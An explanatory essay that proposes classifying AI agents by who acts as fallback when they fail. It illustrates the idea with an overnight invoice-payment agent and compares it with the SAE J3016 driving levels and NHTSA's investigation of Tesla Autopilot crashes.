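# Defining autonomy levels for AI agents by who is the fallback

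## What a fallback is, and how it differs from supervision and liability

An autonomy level is a named step on a scale that describes how people and an automated system divide work and duties. Engineers have used such scales for cars since the 2010s, and researchers and companies now propose them for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by sending messages, changing files or moving money. A level can describe how capable an agent is or how much it does without help. It can also specify the fallback, which is the person or system that must act when the agent fails or leaves the conditions its makers built it for. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out J3016, the best-known driving scale, which defines its levels partly by who the fallback is. Whether scales for agents should do the same is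 a practical question for anyone who has to classify an agent.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent pay its suppliers overnight. At 10 p.m. each day, the agent reads the invoices in the invoice mailbox, compares each one with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived, and instructs the bank to pay those that match. The finance team works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. On a normal night, about 150 payments go out without anyone's attention.

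At 3 a.m., after sending 90 payments, the agent reaches an invoice for €48,000 from a supplier the company has used for years. The order matches, the goods arrived and the amount is right, but the bank account number is new. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have got into its email and substituted their own account number. The agent can't tell which from its files, and finding out means phoning someone at the supplier, who is asleep. The supplier will hold back its next delivery if it isn't paid by noon.

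The supervisor notices that something is wrong, the fallback acts on it, and the liable party bears the loss if that action turns out to be wrong. A finance team might fill all three roles when an agent runs during working hours, but probably not when it runs overnight.

The case is close to current practice. In October 2026 Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which BILL's agent starts and completes invoice payments with no human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). The firms aim to reduce the tedium of reviewing and paying invoices, many of which are recurring and predictable. The payments are for invoices the buyer has approved (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). That approval settles whether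 the company owes the money, but not who acts if something goes wrong between the approval and the payment.

### Capability, permission and level

Capability is what a system can do, and permission is what the company running it allows it to do. Both affect the autonomy level, but neither determines it.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, illustrates the difference between the two with an employee who could do a task alone but still has to seek approval first. Under this framework, reviewers assess an agent's capability to set the maximum autonomy level. They then choose an allowed level at or below that maximum, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can reverse the action, and who is accountable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision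 separate from capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By that definition, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with no one watching.

A more capable invoice agent can have a lower autonomy level than a weaker one. Suppose one company installs the strongest model on the market, which reads invoices in thirty languages and catches duplicates that the clerks miss, but only lets it prepare drafts. A clerk releases every payment in the morning. Another company uses a crude program that can pay only the monthly rent, a fixed amount to the same landlord's account, and software blocks everything else. Nobody checks the payment before the money leaves. Ranking the two agents by capability would give the wrong order for judging which company needs a person at hand.

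Product descriptions don't help much in judging an agent's autonomy level. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* calls the product an autonomous agent, which is true in the sense that it monitors a mailbox and starts processing invoices without instruction from a clerk. But it only creates drafts. A person must approve any posting, and the agent stops and requests assistance when it cannot identify a vendor. Judged by how it divides the duties, its autonomy level is low. Research has a similar problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, separates autonomy from capability much as Feng and colleagues do, but reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

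Permission is also separate from whether anyone can undo the result. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorised it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) classes executing a payment as irreversible. If a clerk approves the €48,000 payment, it is just as irreversible as if the agent had sent it without asking.

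### Five roles

Everyday talk has one phrase, "being in charge of" the agent, for at least five different jobs.

| Role | What it involves for the invoice agent | Who holds it at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Reading, matching and paying invoices | The agent |
| Watching | Following the work as it happens, without waiting for an alert | Nobody |
| Detecting a failure | Establishing that the agent should not pay this invoice | The agent, a separate check, or nobody |
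| Acting as the fallback | Holding the payment, or finding out whether the new account is genuine | Whoever the company has appointed, if anyone |
| Paying for the damage | Absorbing a lost €48,000 or a missed delivery | The company at first; later perhaps a bank, a vendor or an insurer |

A supervisor has to follow the work all the time and notice errors without prompting. Being reachable is much less demanding. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having been monitoring it. Similarly, a clerk asleep beside a phone with the ringer on is receptive to an alert but isn't supervising the agent. A handover happens when the system asks a person to take over a task and the person does, as when the agent calls and the clerk takes over the invoice.

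Common usage blurs the difference between a supervisor and a fallback. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* explains that agents work mostly without intervention and pause when they need someone to verify information, approve a draft or resolve an issue. A person who waits for those pauses is receiving handovers, not supervising in the stricter sense used here, and a manager who reads "supervise" and assumes that somebody is watching the agent will be wrong. The two roles are easy to confuse because a supervisor who spots an error normally fixes it too, and J3016 includes both monitoring and responding in its definition of "supervise". But slides from SAE International list separate questions about whether the driver must supervise the feature and whether the driver will act as fallback, and a driver can be the fallback without having to supervise.

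Detection is the role that people most often forget to assign. A system can request a handover only if something in it has recognised the need for one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, concluded that the agents lacked what they would need to recognise reliably when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Models have improved quickly since the study came out in February, so the finding may not hold for current ones. Anyone who relies on an agent to detect its own failures still has to check that it can.

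The invoice agent's failures can go unnoticed in several ways. The agent may register the new account number but treat it as unimportant, or its server may crash after payment 90, leaving nothing running to send an alert. Simple, separate software covers both cases better than a more capable agent would. One rule compares every account number with the supplier file, and another calls someone if the agent has sent no signal for ten minutes. Without such checks, the problem may go undetected until the real supplier asks at noon where the money is.

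The fallback acts after something has failed. J3016 defines fallback, for cars, as the response after a relevant system failure or after the vehicle leaves its design conditions. Either the user drives on or brings the vehicle to a safe stop, or the system makes the safe stop itself. The standard adds that driving and performing the fallback are distinct functions, and that being able to do one does not guarantee being able to do the other. This distinction applies fairly well to invoices. The agent can match 150 invoices in a night, which the clerk could not do, but it cannot establish who owns a bank account. The clerk can establish that with one phone call, but only during office hours. At 3 a.m. even the clerk can only hold the payment, which is half of the fallback's work.

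Liability differs from being the fallback because it means paying for the damage afterwards, which takes no skill. An insurer may cover the lost €48,000 but will never be the one to stop the transfer. The company's contract with the agent's vendor may make the vendor bear the loss, even though the vendor's staff had no access to the payment and didn't know it was happening. The clerk on call may be the only person able to prevent the loss, yet owe none of it. So naming a fallback does not by itself establish who is liable. J3016 warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones.

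### Roles that pile up and roles that nobody holds

One party can hold several of the five roles. In a two-person firm, the owner may release the payments, watch them, catch the mistakes, fix them and pay for them, and the distinctions hardly matter. They start to matter when the agent holds several roles. Finance departments traditionally split the power to order, approve and pay among different people, so that one person can catch another's error or fraud. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse those controls into a single identity. If the invoice agent is also allowed to update the supplier file, it can enter the thief's account number there, and the separate check on account numbers will then find nothing wrong.

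A role can also be left unfilled, which is harder to notice because nothing looks different until someone is needed. The wholesaler may have a policy that "finance handles exceptions" but no rota for the hours when the agent runs. Hsu and colleagues give an agent the status "U", for unprofiled, if nobody has specified its fallback, permitted actions or limits. They treat a U as a finding that requires the company to fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk. A U does not count as a low or high level of autonomy, which seems right, because a missing fallback is a gap in the arrangement and does not make the agent more autonomous.

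The product alone therefore cannot determine an agent's level. Hsu and colleagues assign levels to the deployment, meaning the particular installation with its model, tools, credentials and accountable owner. If two companies use the same invoice agent but only one has a night desk, only that company has a person who can take over at 3 a.m.

### Operational design domain and safe state

A fallback has to act when the agent fails or operates outside the conditions its makers designed it for, so somebody must have written those conditions down. They are called the operational design domain (ODD), a term borrowed from driving. For a car, they might be motorways, daylight and fair weather. For a financial agent, Hsu and colleagues list the use case, the data, the operational scope, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Some conditions are mundane limits on input. Microsoft's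 Payables Agent takes only PDF invoices that arrive by email, each at most ten pages and five megabytes, and processes no more than 100 emails a day.

The wholesaler's ODD might cover invoices in euros that come from suppliers already on file, match a purchase order, and have unchanged bank details. The 3 a.m. invoice meets all of these conditions but the last. A vaguer ODD, such as "routine supplier invoices", would leave it unclear whether the agent was still inside it, and nobody is available at 3 a.m. to decide. The ODD can also specify which people must be available. If the agent's design relies on a clerk who answers within fifteen minutes, then a reachable clerk is one of its operating conditions, and a night with nobody on call is outside the ODD whatever invoices arrive.

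A safe state is a condition in which a stopped or failed system does no further harm. The equivalent in J3016 is the "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping safely takes more thought for an agent than for a car. If the invoice agent halts after payment 90 and keeps no reliable record of what it has sent, whoever restarts it in the morning may pay 90 suppliers twice. If it holds the doubtful invoice and tells no one, the supplier withholds the delivery at noon. To reach a better safe state, the agent would hold that one payment, complete or cleanly suspend the others, preserve the record and leave a message where the finance team will see it at eight, which leaves four hours for the phone call.

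The invoice agent also has to reach its safe state before it sends a payment instruction. Hsu and colleagues include rolling back changes among the things a well-designed system should be able to do in a failure. That works for an entry in the accounts, but once a payment has left the bank, the company can ask for the money back and may not get it. A design that relies on rollback therefore has no safe state for payments, the agent's most important action.

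### Should a level name the fallback?

Suppose the wholesaler's agent had a level that specified its fallback. If the fallback were a supervisor, the company would have to pay someone to watch the agent overnight. If it were a person who takes over on request, the company would need a rota, a working alert and some evidence that people woken at 3 a.m. make sensible decisions about bank details. If it were the system itself, nobody would need to be awake, but the company would need evidence that the agent reliably holds the payment when it should. A buyer or an auditor could check whether these requirements were met, whereas "highly autonomous" gives them nothing specific to check.

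The European think tank interface has proposed that liability shift from the user towards the developer as an agent's level rises, on the model of the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act. A vendor would then have a financial interest in its agent's level, and might prefer one at which the customer is the fallback.

Another reason to doubt defining levels by the fallback is that naming someone in a level's definition does not ensure that a capable person fills the role. J3016 assigns roles according to a system's design, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. By the same reasoning, a clerk who sleeps through an alert would still be the fallback.

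## How the SAE driving levels assign the fallback

J3016 adapts a set of levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013, in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. A task force at SAE International adopted most of the German scheme for the first edition, in January 2014, and added a level for full automation and many supporting definitions. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) clarified what separates the lower levels, and another edition followed in 2018. SAE wrote the 2021 edition, the fourth according to SAE Update (2022), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number.

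The British Standards Institution still lists SAE International's 2021 text as current, though under review. In August 2023, SAE International and ISO began a project for a successor. The 2021 text differs from the 2018 edition in a few places that affect the fallback.

### The driving task and its parts

The levels divide up a job that J3016 calls the dynamic driving task: everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task has six parts:

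1. Steering.
2. Accelerating and braking.
3. Monitoring the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing to respond.
4. Carrying out the response.
5. Planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking.
6. Making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

J3016 uses the term "object and event detection and response" for watching the road and reacting to what is there, whether a person or a system does it. Decisions about whether, when and where to travel fall outside the driving task, so a navigation app that picks the route automates none of it.

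A system also has to perform its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with no other automation stays at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to the car in front.

The fallback is separate from all six parts, since it matters only after a failure or outside the ODD. SAE International therefore sorts systems by asking who does the driving, who is the fallback and whether the ODD has limits:

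| Level | Who steers, accelerates and brakes | Who watches and responds | Who is the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
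| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A "fallback-ready user" must be qualified and able to drive and must notice when the system signals them to take over, but doesn't have to watch the road.

### What separates each pair of levels

Levels 0, 1 and 2 differ in how much physical control the system has. At Level 1 it either steers or manages the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At all three levels, the driver watches the road and is the fallback.

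Levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road and responds to events. A Level 2 system does part of this, such as detecting lane markings and the car ahead, but there are events it cannot recognise or respond to. A Level 3 system does all of it within its ODD. It also has to monitor whether it is still inside its ODD and not operate outside it, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to judge whether conditions suit the system. The person in the driver's seat is the fallback at both levels, but at Level 3 has a different title and much less to do until the fallback is needed.

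Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is the fallback. A Level 3 car may sometimes bring itself to a safe stop, but it stays at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee one every time. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave an example in an interview for *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021). The car may sense a failure and pull onto the shoulder if there is one, but it can't do so on a bridge without a shoulder.

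The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 also depends on what kind of help a remote person gives. Wendling described a driverless car that can pass a double-parked vehicle only by crossing into the opposite lane. The car is Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. Designers of AI agents could make the same distinction between a clerk who takes over a payment and one who answers a question so that the agent can finish.

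Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the ODD. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could, though it may still have to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, because a human driver would too. A Level 4 system has a narrower ODD, which can be as small as an enclosed airport track. By J3016's definitions, shuttles on such tracks have been Level 4 for decades, even though they are easier to engineer than a Level 3 system that drives on open roads in bad weather.

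The committee acknowledges that the division of roles and the ODD are independent, and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of a system at Levels 1 to 4 therefore includes both its level and its ODD.

Only one of the five boundaries between levels, the one between Levels 3 and 4, depends on who the fallback is. A scale based only on whether a person or the system is the fallback would have two steps, and a car with no automation would be on the same step as a Level 3 car whose user is reading a newspaper. J3016 separates the two because its levels also depend on who watches the road, which determines what the person in the driver's seat can do during the journey. It is therefore only a partial precedent for defining agent levels by fallback.

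### One failed sensor at three levels

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway when its forward radar fails and can no longer reliably detect objects ahead.

At Level 2, the driver has to take over at once, because they should already be watching the road. The closest example in J3016 is a Level 1 steering feature that loses a camera. The feature displays a malfunction message and switches itself off at the same moment, and the driver must immediately resume steering.

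At Level 3, the system issues a request to intervene, an alert that the user should promptly perform the fallback. The car slows down but keeps driving for several seconds so that the user can take over in an orderly way. If the car is still drivable, the user may drive on. If it isn't, or if they think it wiser to stop, they bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder.

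J3016 requires a Level 3 system to be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the user to take over, but does not give an exact number. The 2021 edition adds only that the request must leave the fallback-ready user enough time to respond appropriately. The 2018 edition referred instead to the time that "a typical person" would need. Experiments on takeover times measure how long people actually need.

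However long the driver has to take over, the car must cope by itself until then. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that handing over in a safety- and time-critical situation makes no sense, and that German law already reflects this. The vehicle must manage the critical moment first and hand over afterwards. If a lorry brakes sharply two seconds after the radar fails, the Level 3 system has to respond without it. In practice, a Level 3 car therefore needs some backup for its sensors, even though it has a human fallback.

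At Level 3, detecting problems is mostly the system's job, but the user has some responsibility too. In J3016, SAE International expects the user to respond to alerts and also to notice evident failures elsewhere in the vehicle, whether or not the system reports them. If a tyre bursts, they should feel the car pull to one side and take over. SAE International doesn't expect them to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because that failure isn't apparent and doesn't affect the automated driving.

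At Level 4, the system performs the fallback. It may switch to backup components or drive at reduced speed, then move to the shoulder, turn on the hazard lights and call for help. It may also prompt someone in the driver's seat to take over, but if that person is asleep, the system still brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

The 2018 edition allowed both Level 3 and Level 4 systems to issue a "request to intervene." The 2021 edition reserves the phrase for Level 3, where safety depends on somebody answering. This is an improvement because it distinguishes an alert that a person must answer from one they may ignore, even if the two sound identical from the driver's seat.

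### Why a last-resort stop does not count as fallback

If a Level 3 user does not respond to the request, the car may brake to a controlled stop in its own lane and turn on its hazard lights. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy. A Level 4 or 5 car may do the same after a rare catastrophe, such as losing its main power and then its backup power.

J3016 treats the stop as a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system, because it happens after that system has disengaged or become incapacitated. The stop therefore doesn't count as performing the fallback. At Level 3 the fallback is the user's job, and the stop limits the damage when the user fails to do it. If it did count, a maker could raise a Level 3 car to Level 4 just by programming it to halt in a motorway lane whenever the user doesn't respond.

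The 2018 edition also applied the term to Level 2 cars, some of which brake to a stop when the driver doesn't appear to be supervising. The 2021 edition reserves the term for systems that don't need supervision.

J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition weakens this distinction. The 2021 edition requires a "stable, stopped condition", whereas the 2018 edition required only a condition that reduced the risk of a crash. But the 2021 edition also allows a Level 4 system to meet the requirement by stopping in its current path, depending on the failure and the circumstances. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, reports that United Nations rule text on automated driving also gives stopping in lane, as well as on the shoulder, as an example of an acceptable end state. A car stopped in a live lane may therefore have completed a Level 4 fallback, or it may be there because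 nobody performed the fallback.

Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), argues that Level 4 risks becoming a tautology if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach in the circumstances. Every system that reliably stops would then always reach that condition and count as Level 4, and no system would be Level 3.

To fix this, Smith defines two conditions. The attainable condition is the best state that the driving system can reach, given its own faults. The expected condition is the state that it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the driving system's own limits. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in lane satisfies both conditions. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car could still roll to the shoulder, but the system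 can't detect whether the way is clear. A stop in lane is then the attainable condition but not the expected one, so a Level 4 system that stops there has failed.

Smith concedes that the proposal requires someone to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and it isn't obvious which side a brake actuator belongs on. The proposal still seems better than the present definition, which sets a lower standard for a system with poor backups than for one with good backups. A definition like the present one for AI agents would count the invoice agent as having reached a safe state even if it halted without a record of its payments, as long as it could do no better.

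### Why a Level 2 driver is a supervisor first

J3016 defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably performing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. In both the 2018 and 2021 editions, a note to the definition excludes brief lapses by a Level 1 or 2 system that result from its inherent design limits.

Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a mattress on the motorway, and its software cannot recognise mattresses. The sensors are working and the car keeps steering and holding its speed as designed, so it will hit the mattress unless the driver acts. Under J3016, this is not a system failure. If the weather and the road are also within the ODD, neither of the two events that call for a fallback has happened. The driver who brakes is doing their ordinary share of the driving task, which is to watch the road and respond to whatever the system misses.

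The driver cannot count on an alert, since a system can't warn about an object it has not recognised. Wendling made this point in an interview with Brooke and Visnic about Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Brooke and Visnic, both senior editors at SAE's publishing arm, had asked whether the driver was the "fallback-ready user" in such a case, and Wendling explained that only Level 3 has one. New owners can presumably be confused about the roles too, since even editors who cover the standard professionally can be.

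At Level 2, the fallback column correctly lists the driver, but fallback is the driver's smaller duty. It covers failures and departures from the ODD. The driver also watches and responds for the whole journey, a duty listed in the next column.

An AI agent can have similar lapses. If the invoice agent misreads a smudged 1 as a 7 and pays the wrong amount, nothing has malfunctioned, so the agent has no reason to call anyone. A clerk named as the fallback for failures such as server crashes won't hear about it. To catch the misreading, somebody or something has to check the payments without waiting for an alert. An agent scale that borrowed J3016's definitions would need to specify which kinds of error the fallback covers.

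### How a system gets its level

The manufacturer assigns the level, which expresses its design intent. SAE International says the level isn't measured because no one can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify it. For example, a tester might watch a car pull safely onto the shoulder a thousand times and still not know whether the manufacturer relies on a person to take over on a bridge with no shoulder. From the level and the user instructions, people can learn what role they will have while the system is on.

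Failures in use do not automatically change a system's level. A Level 5 system that meets one road it can't handle is still Level 5. The user of a Level 3 system who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, even though they can't take over while asleep.

There is a good argument for keeping the car's level the same while its user sleeps, even though it sounds perverse. Somebody has to have the duty to take over, and that duty would be useless if it ended when the person neglected it. Reclassifying the car would not make it able to stop itself safely either.

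J3016's treatment of prototypes is harder to defend if a level is meant to identify the fallback. When a company tests an intended Level 4 system, a test driver may watch the road throughout and intervene when necessary. J3016 still classifies the system as Level 4 because that is the intended design of the finished product, even though the test driver must act if the system fails during the test. The same mismatch would arise if a company trialled an invoice agent while a clerk checked every payment. The agent's intended level would describe the product the company hopes to run later, so it wouldn't help the clerk understand their role during the trial.

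The levels are also nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and do not rank the systems. The committee denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2 or 3, or that the numbers imply technical sophistication or an order of deployment. The airport shuttle example supports this. But the numbers run from 0 to 5, and the committee says the distinctions it added to the German scheme provide for a "step-wise progression through the levels". As the numbers rise, jobs pass only from the person to the system, so readers will treat the levels as a ranking despite the committee's notes.

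J3016 doesn't allow fractional levels. A Level 3 system that can stop itself safely in most conditions is still Level 3, not Level 3.5 or a "partial" Level 4. The committee rejects fractions because they would obscure who does what. This seems right, because a person who has to take over on one journey in fifty can't know which one it will be, and so must be ready on all fifty. Wendling also rejected "Level 2-Plus", a label that some suppliers use for their more advanced Level 2 systems, telling Brooke and Visnic, "There are no in-betweens!" A system doesn't perform the whole driving task if a person has to catch its mistakes.

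One car can have several levels, because each level applies to a feature rather than the whole vehicle. A car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the person's role changes as they switch between them. This rule also works well for AI agents, since one agent may both draft emails and move money, and those tasks may call for different levels.

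All these rules rest on the committee's decision that J3016 should describe systems without setting requirements for them. A system that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback isn't Level 4, but J3016 gives no grounds for calling it unsafe or non-compliant. The editors seem to have become stricter about this. In the 2018 edition, a Level 2 driver intervenes as necessary to maintain "safe operation of the vehicle", but the 2021 edition drops the word "safe".

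Wendling defends J3016 as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and coherent, and adds that even its critics need its vocabulary to make their arguments. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but a weaker defence of the levels as information for buyers, because the company that assigns the level also sells the car, and J3016 contains no procedure for challenging the level. Wendling relies on outside pressure to keep companies honest. If a maker promised Level 3 but its system alerted drivers whenever they looked away for more than two seconds, she expects the maker would face serious liability and competitors would call it out.

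In the same post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith hopes that the next edition will separate a feature's aspirational level from its functional level, because he considers the difference legally significant. For AI agents, the corresponding terms are the declared level, which the maker or deployer states, and the effective level, which records and tests show in use. J3016 has only the declared level.

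## How the scheme failed at Level 2

J3016 assigns the job of supervising a Level 2 car to the driver based on the maker's design intent, so a driver who is reading a text message still has that job. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, spent nearly three years investigating how well drivers did the job in Teslas running Autopilot. Tesla classes Autopilot as Level 2. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In April 2024, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars.

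### What the crash investigation found

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out the evidence from the main investigation. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. They studied camera video, event recorders and data logs in depth for 446 of these crashes, from early 2018 to August 2022. For the other 510, they relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts because they had video and logs for only some. They also test-drove Teslas alongside other makers' Level 2 cars.

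They then set aside 489 crashes, about half. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), gives the reasons: too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or a crash unrelated to the investigation. The 489 include 75 crashes with a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also handles junctions and turns on city streets. Tesla classes FSD as Level 2 as well. The other 467 crashes were of three kinds:

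| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left a wet or slippery road with Autosteer on |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering switched Autosteer off, apparently without the driver realising, while cruise control stayed on |

Thirteen of the frontal collisions killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries, but it counted injuries only in the 143 frontal collisions it studied in depth, so the full number is probably higher.

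In 109 of those 143 collisions, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. They estimated five seconds or more in 59 cases, including 19 with more than ten seconds, and less than two seconds in only eight. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 150 metres in five seconds. Investigators could also establish what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. In North Carolina in March 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

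Drivers who brake in time mostly don't crash, so any collection of crashes will contain a lot of late braking. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how often Autopilot drivers miss hazards, and that rate can't be worked out from crashes alone. NHTSA also did not establish that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. After each crash, the investigators estimated when the hazard had become visible, but they already knew where to look.

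The finding that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention holds up despite all this. A few such cases would be enough to show that a driver can pass the check without watching the road, and NHTSA found late or absent reactions across every version of Tesla's hardware.

### Why people supervise reliable automation badly

Psychologists had predicted this well before anyone sold a Level 2 car. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge discussed the operators of automated factories and power plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

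Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both watching an automated process and taking over from it. She cited Norman Mackworth's wartime and post-war research on vigilance, in which people looked out for rare signals on a display, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace some of the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. She also pointed out that skills fade without practice, and that the operator has to step in when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. The operator must also work out what state the process is in, which takes time for someone who has not been controlling it.

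Better automation can make supervision worse. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 100 miles, and its driver, who is used to correcting it, misses one error in 1,000. The car will crash about once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve it until it makes one such error every 10,000 miles. The driver, who now hardly ever sees an error, misses one in five. The car now crashes about once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though it makes a hundredth as many errors. Real drivers may not get worse that quickly, but a company that measures only the system's errors would never find out if they did.

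Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested part of this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers at a flight simulator kept a target centred and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People who only had to monitor did well, which suggests that the volunteers could see the faults but had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. A driver with a phone within reach similarly has something other than monitoring to attend to.

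The best evidence from real roads is *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), which followed the same drivers over time. Ian Reagan, Eric Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts, ten of whom had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month, those ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Ten people in one model of car is a small sample, but the change came with experience, so a short test drive for a safety assessment would miss it.

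In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, reported on a similar trial with Autopilot. Fourteen people drove more than 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 warnings about their attention. As the weeks passed, they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also looked away more and did other things more often in the seconds around each initial warning. They had apparently learned to give the system only as much attention as it required.

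These studies explain why a driver's attention drifts, but not why a car would keep driving when the driver isn't paying attention, or who should have prevented that. The Tesla record contains three separate faults: nobody verified that the driver was supervising, the design made supervision harder, and Tesla, which assigned the job of supervising, could leave the burden of it with the driver.

### Nobody verified that the driver was watching

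J3016 doesn't require a maker to check that the driver is doing their part of the driving. Before the recall, Tesla checked mainly by detecting whether the driver applied a slight force to the steering wheel, which a person can do while looking at a phone. An approval button on the invoice agent would have the same weakness, because a click is evidence that a clerk was at the desk but only weak evidence that they read the invoice.

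Of the three faults, this one has the strongest support in the record. In its filing for recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, Tesla told NHTSA that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes that Tesla made, all through software:

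- Larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two of its models.
- Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls on roads other than highways.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.
- An optional setting under which an accidental override switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises what has happened.

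NHTSA doubted that the remedy worked, and on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, it opened a review (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Cars with the new software had already had 20 crashes of the same kinds as before: nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental override. When NHTSA's engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began to warn the driver. Owners of existing cars had to turn on the override setting in a menu, and the engineers found that drivers could change it while driving.

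The 20 crashes don't establish that the remedy failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, which is the right comparison, but does not appear to have published a conclusion. Almost 99% of the cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so missed updates aren't the problem.

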